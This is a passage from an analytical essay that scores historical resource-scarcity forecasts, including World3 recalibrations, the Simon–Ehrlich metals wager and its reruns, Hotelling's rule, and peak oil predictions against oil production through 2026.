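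| Study | Scenario closest to the data | When growth ends or output falls |
|---|---|---|
| Turner, 2008 | Standard run | Collapse around the middle of the century |
| Turner, 2014 | Standard run | Output per person falls from about 2015 |
| Herrington, 2021 | "Comprehensive technology" and doubled stock | Growth halts by about 2030 |
| Nebel and colleagues, 2023 | Recalibrated run | Collapse between 2024 and 2030 |
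| Warm, 2026 | Recalibrated run with a larger stock | Peak in about 2025 or 2026 |

Since 2014, these studies have mostly placed the downturn within a few years of publication, and Warm moved the date later after the downturn did not occur. Refitting a model to new data is normal practice, but if a larger assumed stock can explain each further year of growth, growth alone can never be evidence against the model. The period predicted in the 2023 study has four years left, although its researchers warned against relying on the exact timing.

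The standard run does poorly on the four points used to score the earlier forecasts. On quantity, Jorgen Randers, one of the original authors, conceded in 2000 that fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the run assumed, and he came to see pollution as the more likely limit. On the date, output did not collapse in about 2015, though the MIT team had said that the exact timing meant nothing. On mechanism, Turner estimated that oil extraction used 5% to 10% of capital, well below the roughly 40% that would stop growth in the example above. The predicted consequence, a fall in world population, is not due until about 2030. The team was much more confident that, without a major change in the system, growth in population and industry would stop within a century, or by 2072.

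## The Simon–Ehrlich wager and the long record of metal prices

Economists objected to World3 because they expected rising prices to bring new supplies and substitutes long before a mineral ran short. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who was unusually confident of this, made a bet on it with the biologist Paul Ehrlich.

Ehrlich was famous for *The Population Bomb* (1968), which warned that population growth would outrun food and resources. He had also said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Simon replied in *Social Science Quarterly* by offering to bet $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, as long as governments did not control their prices. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, accepted, and Simon then cut the stake to $1,000.

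Simon let his opponents choose the materials and the period, and they chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten for ten years from 29 September 1980. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal. If the basket's real price had risen by the end, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it had fallen, they would pay him. Ehrlich's side could lose no more than its stake, since a price cannot fall below zero, but Simon's possible loss had no limit. The bet was void if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. Iraq had invaded Kuwait seven weeks earlier, but American bombing did not begin until January 1991.

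Ehrlich reasoned that the earth holds a fixed amount of each metal and that a growing population uses more every year, so metals must become scarcer and more expensive. Simon agreed that more people could make a metal scarce and expensive for a while. But a high price gives people a reason to use less, look for new deposits, invent substitutes and recycle. New mining methods and substitutes remain available after the shortage ends, so Simon expected the price to fall below its level before the shortage.

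### The settlement, metal by metal

Consumer prices rose by about 58% over the ten years, so each $200 of metal had to be worth $316 in 1990 to keep up with inflation. Tin cost $8.72 a pound at the start, so $200 bought 22.9 pounds. At the 1990 price of $3.88, that tin was worth $89, which left Ehrlich's side $227 short on tin.

The table repeats the calculation for the other metals. The copper row is approximate because it uses annual average prices, including a 1990 figure from the price-tracking website MetalCharts. The last row is the remainder of the $576.07 that Ehrlich paid.

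| Metal | Price per pound, 1980 | Price per pound, 1990 | Value of the $200 stake in 1990 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | $8.72 | $3.88 | $89 | $227 |
| Chromium | $3.90 | $3.70 | $190 | $126 |
| Copper | $1.01 | $1.21 | $240 | $76 |
| Nickel and tungsten together | | | $485 | $147 |
| Total | | | $1,004 | $576 |

Annual average prices give a different breakdown of the decline by metal. Hannah Ritchie found in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) that tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% in real terms, copper by around 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. All five metals became cheaper on either set of prices.

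The basket's price fell by 36% after inflation, the figure given in Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*. Ehrlich paid $576 in 1990 dollars, when the original $1,000 was equivalent to about $1,580, so the payment doesn't represent a fall of 58%. Before adjusting for inflation, the basket was worth almost exactly what it had cost. Copper's price did not fall in those terms, though accounts of the wager often state that all five metals' prices did.

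Ehrlich named no tonnages, so his forecast can't be scored on quantity. He was wrong about the date. He was also wrong to expect population growth to make the metals more expensive, since they became cheaper while the world's population grew by 850 million, or 19%. His wider warnings about the consequences were no more accurate. Sabin (2013), in *Betting the Future of the Planet*, a chapter of a history of the wager, finds that food production kept pace with population and that life expectancy rose nearly everywhere.

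### Why the metals became cheaper in the 1980s

The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet*, by a writer who had worked in the metals trade, attributes Simon's win to three metals and gives a separate cause for each one's price fall. Copper companies began to leach oxidised ores with acid, which opened up large deposits that smelters could not use. This is close to what Simon had in mind.

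Tin's price fell for a different reason. The International Tin Council, a cartel of governments, had been buying tin to keep the price artificially high, and the price collapsed when the council ran out of money in 1985. Simon's original offer excluded materials under government control, so tin arguably did not belong in the basket. It accounted for almost 40% of what Ehrlich paid, but Simon would have won comfortably on the other four metals.

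The writer attributes the fall in tungsten prices to exports from China as it opened to trade and from the collapsing Soviet Union. The Soviet Union did not dissolve until the end of 1991, so Chinese exports are the more likely explanation for the 1990 price. He does not think Simon was merely lucky, because he believes new methods, new producers and failed cartels come along often enough to bring prices down over the long run. The wager covered only one decade, so it cannot settle that claim.

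### Was Simon lucky?

The starting date helped Simon. Sabin points out that 1980 came at the end of a decade of mostly rising metal prices, and tin was at a historic high. Nickel and chromium were more expensive in 1989, a year before the bet ended, than in 1980, according to Our World in Data.

Several researchers have rerun the wager over other periods. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) simulated buying the same basket of metals in each year from 1900 and selling it ten years later, using US Geological Survey prices adjusted for inflation with the consumer price index. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 bets. With one more year of data, Kiel and colleagues (2010) raised this to 61.6% of 99 bets, and found that he would also have won 59.5% of bets lasting 25 years. The decade of the actual wager was among the 15 worst for him. They concluded that Simon's victory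 owed more to luck than to insight.

Pooley and Tupy replied in *Luck or insight?* (2020) by dividing the price of the metals by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers, which gives the hours of work needed to buy the basket. On that measure, Simon won slightly more than half of the bets.

| Study | Bets | Price measured against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, 2009 | 98 ten-year periods, 1900–2007 | Consumer prices | Ehrlich wins 61.2% |
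| Kiel and colleagues, 2010 | 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | Consumer prices | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Human Progress, all years | 110 ten-year periods, 1900–2019 | Hourly pay | Simon wins 54.2% |
| Human Progress, without war years | 73 ten-year periods | Hourly pay | Simon wins 69.9% |
| Our World in Data, 2025 | Each metal separately, by decade since 1900 | Consumer prices | About even |

A win rate of 61% is weaker evidence of rising scarcity than it looks, because each ten-year period shares nine of its years with the next and 109 years contain only about ten separate decades. A fair coin tossed ten times has a 38% chance of landing heads at least six times.

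The rules of the bet also favour Ehrlich's side when prices swing without any trend. Suppose a bet covers $200 worth of each of two metals. In the first decade, one metal doubles in price and the other halves, so they are worth $400 and $100, or $500 in total, and Ehrlich wins. In the next decade, both prices return to where they started. A new bet of $200 on each metal again ends at $500, because the cheap metal has doubled and the expensive one has halved. Ehrlich has won both bets, although neither metal is more expensive than it was 20 years earlier. Kiel and colleagues rightly followed the 1980 terms, which called for equal dollar amounts of each metal, but those terms can give Ehrlich a majority of wins even if prices have no long-term trend. Ritchie's test avoids this problem by treating each metal separately, and its result was about even.

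### Consumer prices, wages and wars

Pooley and Tupy's figures explain most of their disagreement with Kiel and colleagues. Between 1900 and 2019, the price of the basket rose about thirtyfold before adjusting for inflation, roughly as much as US consumer prices, while blue-collar pay rose about 236-fold. The metals therefore cost about the same relative to other goods as in 1900, but 87% less relative to an hour's pay.

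Dividing metal prices by wages is a sensible way to measure how affordable metals are. But wages rose almost eightfold relative to consumer prices, so a metal's price could have risen sevenfold relative to other goods and the metal would still have counted as more abundant. Most of the improvement comes from workers producing more per hour throughout the economy, not just in mining. Comparing metal prices with the prices of other goods is more informative about scarcity, and it is also the measure the two sides had agreed to use.

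The choice of inflation index also matters, mainly over long periods. Economists have argued that the consumer price index overstated inflation because it was slow to account for new and better products. If it did so by one percentage point a year, the metals' real price fell by about 30% between 1980 and 1990 rather than 36%, and Simon still won. But over the 119 years to 2019, the same error compounds to a factor of 3.3. A metal whose CPI-adjusted price was the same in 2019 as in 1900 would then have more than tripled in real price.

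Pooley and Tupy's best result for Simon depends on the war clause, under which they removed the two world wars, Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror. This raised Simon's share of wins from 54% to 70%. Excluding the world wars is reasonable, since armies bid up metal prices for reasons unrelated to the amount in the ground. Excluding the War on Terror is harder to justify, because it used comparatively little metal and coincided with the commodity boom of the 2000s, when Chinese industry was buying metals on an enormous scale. The ten years to 2008 were Ehrlich's best in the series, so leaving them out removes some of the strongest evidence against Simon.

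### Prices from 1900 to 2026

Ritchie argues that ten years was too short to test either man's theory, since both were about the long run. Aluminium shows how much prices can move for reasons unrelated to scarcity. According to USGS's *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013), aluminium reached a record $1.42 a pound in July 2008 and fell to $0.63 by February 2009. The financial crisis had cut demand from carmakers and builders, while the amount of aluminium ore in the world had barely changed.

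Over the whole century, Ritchie found that the five prices fluctuated around a fairly steady level, with chromium a possible exception. Meanwhile, world copper output grew 40-fold and nickel output 250-fold. She also cites research on a wider range of minerals that found no real trend in prices since 1840. This persuaded her that Simon's view of scarcity was closer to the truth, even though she scored the individual decades as a tie.

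Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* follows the bet to 2024 using 42 commodity prices compiled by the economist David Jacks. Simon would also have won in 1990 if he had bet on all 42. By 2010 Chinese demand had pushed the prices of chromium, copper and nickel above their 1980 levels, but the index of all 42 commodities was still lower. In 2020 the index was lower again, as were the wager's metals apart from tungsten, which the index does not include. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then raised prices sharply in 2022, especially for chromium, of which Russia is a major supplier. By 2024 only copper and chromium were still more expensive than in 1980.

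If the bet had started in 1900, Kirchner's verdict would depend on when it ended. Simon would have been clearly ahead for the first 99 years, but by 2024 copper and nickel were the only metals in the bet that were cheaper in real terms than in 1900. Jacks finds a modest upward trend in prices since 1950 for the 42 commodities as a whole. Kirchner considers the trend so slight that it still fits Simon's view better than Ehrlich's. That is fair as a comparison with Ehrlich's forecasts, but the trend fits less well with Simon's stronger claim that shortages leave prices lower than before.

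Prices have risen further since 2024. Copper passed $13,000 a tonne for the first time in January 2026, about 50% above its inflation-adjusted 1980 average. Tungsten more than doubled in price during 2025, after China, by far the largest producer, began requiring export licences. The tungsten rise, at least, resulted from trade policy rather than any finding that the world held less of the metal than expected.

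### Bets on oil and timber

A later wager, on oil prices, ended much like the first. In 2005 the investment banker Matthew Simmons, who thought Saudi oil output was near its limit, bet that oil, then about $65 a barrel, would average more than $200 in 2010. The journalist John Tierney and Simon's widow, Rita Simon, took the other side for $5,000. Oil averaged $80 in 2010, and Sabin calculates that it had risen by less than 10% after inflation. The bet had looked much closer in July 2008, when oil briefly cost more than $140.

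People who expected cheaper resources also lost some bets. In 1996 Simon bet $1,000 with David South, a forestry professor, that the real price of timber would fall over five years. He paid after a year because he no longer expected to win. In 2000 the economist Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi bet South that the real price of oil would fall from about $30 a barrel to $25 by 2010. The price was $81 when he settled. Retellings of the 1980 wager rarely mention either bet, which makes the optimists' record look better than it was.

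### Extraction costs and Hotelling's rule

Prices reflect cartels, wars and recessions, so Barnett and Morse tried to measure scarcity more directly in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963). They reasoned that a country forced to turn to poorer deposits would need more labour and capital per tonne. They calculated this cost for American farms, mines, forests and fisheries from 1870 to 1957. For minerals it fell by roughly three quarters, even though output grew enormously. Only forestry clearly became more costly. Adelman later found much the same for oil.

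Falling costs are good evidence that mining had not become harder, but they reflect the deposits companies were already working. Part of the saving came from machines that ran on cheap fuel. If technology improved quickly enough, costs could also keep falling until the good ore was nearly gone.

The owner of a mine has to consider the future as well. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out what a well-informed owner should do. A tonne of metal in the ground is worth its price, p, minus the cost of extracting it, c. The owner can sell now and earn interest on the proceeds, or wait. If p − c is expected to grow more slowly than money in the bank, everyone sells now, which pushes the price down today. If it is expected to grow faster, everyone waits, and the price rises today. Owners are content to do some of each only if the difference grows at the rate of interest, r:

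p(t) − c(t) = (p(0) − c(0))·e^(rt)

Hotelling's rule predicts that a metal's scarcity rent, the difference between its price and its extraction cost, grows over time. Owners can charge this rent only because the metal is limited. If the extraction cost is constant, the price must rise with the rent. But if the cost is falling, the price can stay flat or even fall for years while the metal is being depleted.

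Suppose a metal costs $8,000 a tonne to extract and sells for $10,000, which leaves a rent of $2,000. The interest rate is 5%, and better technology lowers the cost by 2.5% a year.

| Year | Extraction cost | Scarcity rent | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 | $6,230 | $3,297 | $9,528 |
| 20 | $4,852 | $5,437 | $10,289 |
| 30 | $3,779 | $8,963 | $12,742 |
| 40 | $2,943 | $14,778 | $17,721 |

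Simon would win a ten-year bet on this metal, even though its owners know exactly how much is left and are already charging more for its scarcity each year. After 20 years the price is still almost at its starting level, and then it climbs steeply. The price in the single-mineral model in *The Limits to Growth* followed a similar path, staying low for decades and then rising suddenly.

Prices can also stay flat during depletion for other reasons. Hotelling assumed that owners know the size of the stock, but in practice they have to guess. If they wrongly expect new discoveries or a cheap substitute, they won't save any of the resource to sell later, and the price will stay low until they learn otherwise. Demand may also fall along with supply. And because prices leave out much of the environmental damage, mining poorer ore can do more harm without raising the price to the buyer.

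The longer a price stays flat, the harder it becomes to explain this way. In the example, the price rises 77% in 40 years, but the real prices of the wager's metals stayed roughly level for a century while output multiplied. A very distant shortage could still go unnoticed, because a rent of only $100 a tonne, growing at 3% a year, would reach about $2,000 after 100 years, which is easy to miss among the ordinary swings of a metal that sells for $10,000. The more likely explanation for most metals is that companies kept adding to reserves, and each addition reduced the value of the tonnes already in the ground.

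Metal prices are therefore fairly good evidence that buyers and sellers did not expect a shortage soon, and that they were mostly right. But they are a poor guide to what would happen if demand suddenly grew much faster than expected, because owners set their prices by the growth they foresee. The nearest test on record is the boom of the 2000s, when Chinese demand raised the prices of several metals above their 1980 levels for years. Mines expanded, and prices had mostly drifted down again by 2020.

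### The counter-offer of 1995

Ehrlich was unimpressed by his defeat. Meadows quotes him comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and remarks, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is going well so far. He still thought the metals would become more expensive eventually, but considered this minor next to the damage people were doing to the planet. He seems to have softened later. In Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), written after Ehrlich's death that March, a friend recalls him admitting that he had not known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how markets bring down commodity prices.

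The friend nevertheless thinks Ehrlich was right about something more important. A shortage of copper raises its price and gives people a reason to find more, but nobody sells a stable climate or clean air, so no price rises when they are lost. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider based their next offer on losses of this kind. They proposed 15 bets of $1,000 each that various trends, none of them metal prices, would worsen between 1994 and 2004. They expected higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide in the air, less tropical forest, fewer species, less farmland and firewood per person, more deaths from AIDS and a wider gap between rich and poor.

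Simon refused. He compared the offer to declining to bet on how well athletes will perform at the next Olympics and betting on the condition of the track instead. He cared about human welfare and proposed betting on measures of it, such as life expectancy, food supply and deaths from disease. He also argued that bad government policy could cause environmental damage, and that people clean up their surroundings as they grow richer.

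Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won. Caplan, in *Truth Serum*, quotes their scores.

| Bets decided on data up to | Ehrlich and Schneider | Simon | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| The latest data in 2021 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Extending the period helped Simon partly because AIDS deaths rose as predicted but later fell steeply. On Simon's own measures, the result was reversed. Life expectancy was 2.6 years higher in 2004 than in 1994 and had reached 72.6 years by 2018, and people ate more fish per head if farmed fish are included. The only measure that worsened was skin cancer, which Simon had suggested as a sign of damage to the ozone layer and which became slightly more common.

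Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events largely vindicated Simon's optimism, although he would have lost the 15 proposed bets by 11 to 1. Their conclusion depends on accepting his measures in place of those in the bets. They have a point about some of the bets. Caplan, an economist, notes that people burn less firewood as they grow richer, so a fall in firewood per person may be a sign of progress. The bets on carbon dioxide and species loss are harder to dismiss. Each side had proposed measures on which it expected to do well, and both were mostly right.

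Sabin also questions how well the improvements Simon liked to cite support his faith in markets. American air became cleaner partly because environmentalists spent years campaigning for laws that forced manufacturers to remove lead from petrol and fit cars with cleaner exhaust systems.

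## Peak oil forecasts from 1998 to 2010 and what oil production did next

Ehrlich lost his bet because metals became cheaper, but for a while oil seemed to be getting more expensive. In 1998, when oil cost about $13 a barrel, the petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère published *The End of Cheap Oil* in *Scientific American*. They forecast that world output of conventional oil would start to decline before 2010 and that prices could rise radically. Ten years later oil briefly cost more than $140 a barrel.

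In Resilience's *Revisiting "The End of Cheap Oil"* (2008), Laherrère recalled that he and Campbell had written four studies of oil and gas, totalling about 1,350 pages, before their article. It reached far more people than earlier warnings had. The editor who introduced Campbell's *Looking back 10 years* thought the article had spurred activists to act and prepared the way for many books on peak oil.

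### How Campbell and Laherrère reached a peak before 2010

Trade journals put the world's proved oil reserves at 1,020 billion barrels at the start of 1998, or 43 years of output on the static index, and reserves appeared to be growing. Campbell and Laherrère thought that the figure was too high and that the growth was not real.

Campbell and Laherrère particularly doubted the figures from OPEC. The more reserves a member country reported, the more oil it could export under the cartel's quotas. In the late 1980s six of the 11 members raised their reported reserves by 42% to 197%, adding 287 billion barrels, although nobody had made a major discovery or a technical breakthrough in those countries. Campbell and Laherrère accepted that the earlier estimates had been cautious and that some increase was reasonable, but not one this large.

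Campbell and Laherrère used a database of some 18,000 oil fields that Petroconsultants, a Geneva firm, had built up over 40 years. For each field they wanted a middle estimate, the amount of oil that it had a 50% chance of exceeding. American companies reported less, because regulators let them count only oil that they were about 90% likely to recover. The former Soviet countries reported far more, roughly what they had a 10% chance of recovering. Using middle estimates, Campbell and Laherrère put the world's conventional oil reserves at about 850 billion barrels at the end of 1996.

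Campbell and Laherrère next estimated how much undiscovered oil remained. During the 1990s, companies had discovered an average of seven billion barrels a year. In 1997 they extracted more than three times that amount, yet official reserves rose by 11 billion barrels, mainly because companies had raised their estimates for old fields. Official tables counted these increases in the year of the revision, as if someone had just found the oil. Campbell and Laherrère counted them in the year the field was discovered. If a company found a field in 1955, thought it held one billion barrels, and raised the figure to three billion in 1995, they would count the extra two billion in 1955.

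After doing this for every field, the two geologists found that discoveries had peaked in the early 1960s and declined steadily since. They extended the decline to zero to estimate the total amount of oil that companies would ever find. They also checked the estimate in several other ways, such as plotting the oil discovered in Africa against the number of exploratory wells, which gave a curve that flattened out towards 192 billion barrels. They concluded that the industry had already found about 90% of the world's conventional oil.

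The world had extracted just over 800 billion barrels by the end of 1997. Campbell and Laherrère estimated that known fields and future discoveries would supply about another 1,000 billion, for an ultimately recoverable total of about 1,800 billion. By Hubbert's rule, output would peak at the halfway point of 900 billion barrels, which the world would reach in 2002 at the 1997 rate of output. They allowed a few more years because the Gulf countries had held back output since the 1970s and had more of their oil left. They expected these countries to make up the shortfall until about 2010, when many of them would also have passed the halfway point.

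As in earlier forecasts, assuming more oil did not delay the predicted peak by much. Campbell and Laherrère cited two researchers who assumed much more remaining oil than their own estimate. Craig Bond Hatfield assumed 1,550 billion barrels and still expected a peak within 15 years, and John Edwards assumed 2,036 billion and expected it in 2020.

Backdating shows more accurately how well explorers were doing, but it makes recent discoveries look smaller than they will turn out to be, because their owners have had less time to raise their estimates. Using middle estimates was supposed to prevent this, since their errors should cancel out. In Nehring's two American regions, however, estimates for old fields kept growing for decades, which suggests that the errors might not cancel out. Campbell and Laherrère dismissed most such growth as an artefact of reporting.

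### Eight forecasts and their outcomes

In 1989 Campbell wrongly dated the peak in oil production to that same year. By 2002 he expected output of all liquid fuels, including unconventional oil, to peak in 2010.

Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, extended Hubbert's straight line to a world total of about 2,013 billion barrels. In 2005 he predicted, half in jest, that the world would have used half of that total on Thanksgiving Day that year. Simmons, who lost the bet on the 2010 oil price, concentrated on Saudi Arabia. In *Twilight in the Desert* (2005), he argued from technical papers by engineers who had worked there that a few ageing giant fields supplied most of the country's oil and could soon decline.

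The Energy Watch Group, a German network of scientists and politicians, said in 2007 that oil production had peaked in 2006. It forecast that output would fall from 81 million barrels a day to 58 million in 2020. A taskforce of British companies, including Virgin and the power company Scottish and Southern Energy, warned in 2008 that output would peak by 2013. The UK Energy Research Centre reviewed the evidence in 2009 and was more cautious, judging that conventional oil would probably peak before 2030, with a significant risk of a peak before 2020.

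| Forecaster | Issued | Oil covered | Predicted peak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | 1989 | Conventional | 1989 | Wrong. Output grew until about 2005 |
| Campbell and Laherrère | 1998 | Conventional | Before 2010 | Roughly right. Output levelled off, but has hardly fallen |
| Campbell | 2002 | All liquids | 2010 | Wrong. Output was about 20% higher in 2025 |
| Deffeyes | 2005 | Crude | Late 2005 | Wrong. Output has since risen by about a tenth |
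| Simmons | 2005 | Saudi crude | At or near its peak | Wrong. Output was about a tenth higher in 2022 |
| Energy Watch Group | 2007 | Crude and some other liquids | 2006 | Wrong. Output was nearly 90 million barrels a day in 2020, despite the pandemic |
| UK industry taskforce | 2008 | All liquids | By 2013 | Wrong. Output rose in most years afterwards |
| UK Energy Research Centre | 2009 | Conventional | Probably before 2030 | Open. Output has grown little |

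Every forecast that covered all kinds of oil failed. Forecasts limited to conventional oil did better, but they were less useful for judging whether there would be enough petrol.

### Official forecasts that were too high

Governments and their agencies made the opposite mistake. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries set up after the 1973 oil shock, projected in 2000 that the world would use 95.8 million barrels a day in 2010. Actual use was about 88 million, so the projection was about 9% too high. The IEA was much further off on price, which it assumed would be a little over $20 a barrel throughout the decade. The average in 2010 was $80.

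The two errors are connected. The IEA first estimated how much oil people would want at a low price, then subtracted what other countries could produce and assumed that OPEC would supply the rest. The Paley Commission had used much the same method for metals. If oil had stayed near $20, people might well have wanted 95.8 million barrels a day, but producers could not have supplied that much at that price.

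The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) was also too optimistic. Campbell and Laherrère quoted its forecast that demand would reach about 40 billion barrels a year by 2020, or 110 million a day. In 2019, before the pandemic, the world used about 100 million a day. In 2004 the IEA projected 121 million barrels a day for 2030, and by 2008 it had cut that projection to 106 million.

An error of 9% over ten years is much smaller than the Energy Watch Group's error of more than 30% over 13 years. But anyone who relied on official forecasts in 2000 would have been unprepared for the price of oil in 2008.

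### The plateau and the price rise of 2005 to 2008

World crude output stayed at about 74 million barrels a day from 2005 to 2008. It had never before stalled for so long while prices rose steeply. Oil cost about $65 a barrel in mid-2005 and averaged almost $100 in 2008. Under the economics Simon relied on, prices that high should have increased production, but for several years they did not.

Depletion was part of the cause. North Sea output was falling, and Campbell and Laherrère had correctly forecast that British and Norwegian production would peak around the turn of the millennium. Cantarell, Mexico's largest field, produced about 2.1 million barrels a day in 2004 and about a third of that in 2009. Companies elsewhere had to replace the lost output before world production could grow.

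Other causes were unrelated to depletion. Oil companies had invested little after the low prices of 1998, and new fields take many years to develop. War in Iraq and unrest in Nigeria held back output, while China's demand was growing quickly. Saudi Arabia produced less in 2007 than in 2005, which seemed to support Simmons, but its output later exceeded the 2005 level.

The economist James Hamilton calculated in 2009 that without the price rise, the American economy would have grown slowly between late 2007 and the autumn of 2008 instead of entering a recession. The banking crisis then made the recession far worse and cut demand for oil, and the price fell to about $40 a barrel by the end of 2008.

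### How tight oil ended the plateau

Most of the oil that ended the plateau came from American shale and similar rock that geologists had known about for decades. The pores in such rock are tiny and poorly connected, unlike those in an ordinary reservoir, so very little oil flows to an ordinary well.

Companies solved this by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing. They drilled down to the oil-bearing layer, often two or three kilometres below the surface, then turned the drill sideways to follow it. A vertical well through a layer 30 metres thick touches only 30 metres of it, but a horizontal well can follow it for three kilometres. They then fractured the rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. The water opened cracks, and the sand kept them open so oil could flow to the well.

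Neither technique was new in 2005. Companies had been fracturing wells since the 1940s, and in the late 1990s a Texas firm, Mitchell Energy, learned to do it cheaply in shale that contained gas. Other firms added horizontal drilling over the next few years. They produced so much gas that its price collapsed after 2008. Meanwhile, oil recovered to $80 a barrel and cost about $110 from 2011 to 2013, so drillers moved their rigs from gas to oil.

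They also needed a constant supply of money, because output from tight oil wells falls quickly. The IEA's *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025) estimates that tight oil and shale gas output would fall by more than 35% within 12 months if all investment stopped. Tight oil output is now about nine million barrels a day, so companies have to add more than three million barrels a day each year to keep it level. For much of the 2010s they spent more on drilling than they earned from selling oil, and borrowed the difference. Borrowing was cheap because the US Federal Reserve kept its interest rate close to zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015.

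The tight oil industry survived the end of high oil prices and low interest rates, which suggests that it did not depend entirely on them. The new supply helped bring the price of oil down from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in January 2016. Many drillers went bankrupt, and US output fell by about a tenth. Output then recovered and soon passed its previous level, at prices of $50 to $70, because the surviving companies had learned to drill faster and get more from each well. According to iDNES.cz's *ExxonMobil chce v roce 2027 těžit nejvíc ropy a plynu* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, ExxonMobil can now cover its costs in the Permian Basin at less than $35 a barrel.

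The table shows output in millions of barrels a day. World figures include all liquids and are rounded, except for the latest month.

| Period | US crude | World, all liquids |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 | 85 |
| 2008 | 5.0 | 87 |
| 2014 | 8.8 | 94 |
| 2019 | 12.3 | 100 |
| 2025 | 13.7 | 106 |
| Latest month | 14.0 (September 2026) | 105.4 (October 2026) |

American crude accounted for almost half of the growth in world output between 2008 and 2025. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) forecasts an average of 13.8 million barrels a day for this year, which would beat the 2025 record. September production was only 4,000 barrels a day below the monthly record of October 2025, according to EIA data reported by iDNES.cz. Weekly estimates are less reliable but more recent, and Report.az's *US oil production hits record 14.088 million barrels per day* (2026)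 reports a new high for the week ending 27 November.

Tight oil supports the economists' view that high prices lead to new supply, although the response was slow. Oil prices began to climb in about 2004, and the surplus that brought them down arrived ten years later.

### What the peak forecasters got right

Conventional oil production did almost stop growing. The IEA found that conventional fields supplied 97% of the world's oil in 2000 and 77% in 2024. Total output rose from about 75 million barrels a day to about 100 million over that period, so conventional output rose only from about 73 million to about 77 million. Unconventional oil, mostly from American tight rock and Canadian oil sands, supplied more than four-fifths of the growth in total output.

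Even that small increase consists largely of liquids produced with natural gas. The IEA accepted years ago that conventional crude production had probably peaked. Its outlook for 2010 put the peak in 2006, and its outlook for 2018 put it in 2008, at about 69.5 million barrels a day. Both dates are within the period that Campbell and Laherrère gave. But the IEA reported in 2018 that conventional crude production had since fallen by only about 2.5 million barrels a day, or less than 4% in ten years. Campbell and Laherrère had expected production to follow a bell curve, with a gradual but continuing decline after the peak.

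Peak oil forecasters were also right that the industry has to work hard to keep output from falling. The IEA examined the records of about 15,000 fields and found that output from a conventional oil field falls by an average of 5.6% a year after its peak. A field that declines at this rate loses half its output in about 12 years, though rates vary widely between fields.

| Type of conventional oil field | Decline per year after the peak |
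|---|---|
| Middle East | 1.8% |
| Supergiant | 2.7% |
| Onshore | 4.2% |
| Europe | 9.7% |
| Deep offshore | 10.3% |
| Small | more than 11.6% |

Those declines occur even though companies keep investing in their fields. The IEA estimates that if all investment stopped, world output would fall by about 8%, or 5.5 million barrels a day, each year. In 2010 the equivalent loss would have been 3.9 million. The loss would be larger now partly because output is higher, but also because more of it comes from fast-declining sources such as tight oil. Since 2019 companies have devoted nearly 90% of their spending on oil and gas production to offsetting declines. Their total production spending was due to reach about $570 billion in 2025.

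New conventional fields cannot fill a gap quickly, because they have taken almost 20 years on average to go from exploration licence to first oil. To keep output at its present level until 2050, the world would need more than 45 million barrels a day from new conventional fields. The IEA thinks that oil already discovered but not yet approved for development, about 230 billion barrels, could supply 28 million barrels a day of this. The rest would require discovering ten billion barrels a year, slightly more than companies have found in recent years.

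The same figures suggest that the total of 1,800 billion barrels was too low. Producers have extracted roughly 700 billion barrels of conventional crude since the end of 1997, bringing the amount extracted to about 1,500 billion. If Campbell and Laherrère's total were right, only 300 billion would be left, enough for 12 years at the present rate of production. Production following a logistic curve with that total would now be 44% below its peak.

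A rough calculation suggests that far more is left. If annual output P shrinks at a rate r for ever, future output adds up to P/r. Conventional crude output is about 25 billion barrels a year, so even if all of it declined at 5.6% a year from now on, the fields in production would yield another 450 billion. Adding the 230 billion barrels awaiting approval brings the total to about 2,200 billion, even with no further discoveries. Discoveries have also not dwindled towards zero. The 1998 total allowed for only about 150 billion barrels of new finds, and companies would have passed that by 2020 if they had kept finding seven billion a year, as they did in the 1990s.

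Campbell and Laherrère were more wrong about how quickly companies could produce unconventional oil than about how much of it there was. Their estimate of 700 billion barrels over 60 years, which they called sceptical, averages 32 million barrels a day, more unconventional oil than the world produces now. But they thought companies would lack the time and money to raise output quickly enough, and they had in mind heavy oil in Venezuela and tar sands in Canada, not American shale. Because they expected unconventional oil to arrive slowly, they expected the Middle Eastern members of OPEC to have about half of the market by 2010, but the actual share was less than a third.

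Analysts can easily mistake a political event for depletion. In "The End of Cheap Oil" (1998), Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère wrote that oil output in the former Soviet Union, down 45% since 1987, was closely following a Hubbert curve. The drop coincided with the collapse of the Soviet economy, and by 2019 the same countries were producing more oil than they had in 1987.

Campbell and Laherrère therefore forecast the quantity badly and the date well, provided that their forecast is about conventional crude. They were half right about the mechanism, since old fields declined as they said but another kind of oil made up the loss. Their price forecast is harder to judge. The severe rise they warned of did arrive, and prices have hardly ever fallen back to the very low levels of 1998. Even in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, oil cost about twice as much as in 1998 after inflation.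 But they also wrote that the next crunch would not be as temporary as those of the 1970s, and prices fell by more than half after 2014.

### War in 2026 and other losses unrelated to depletion

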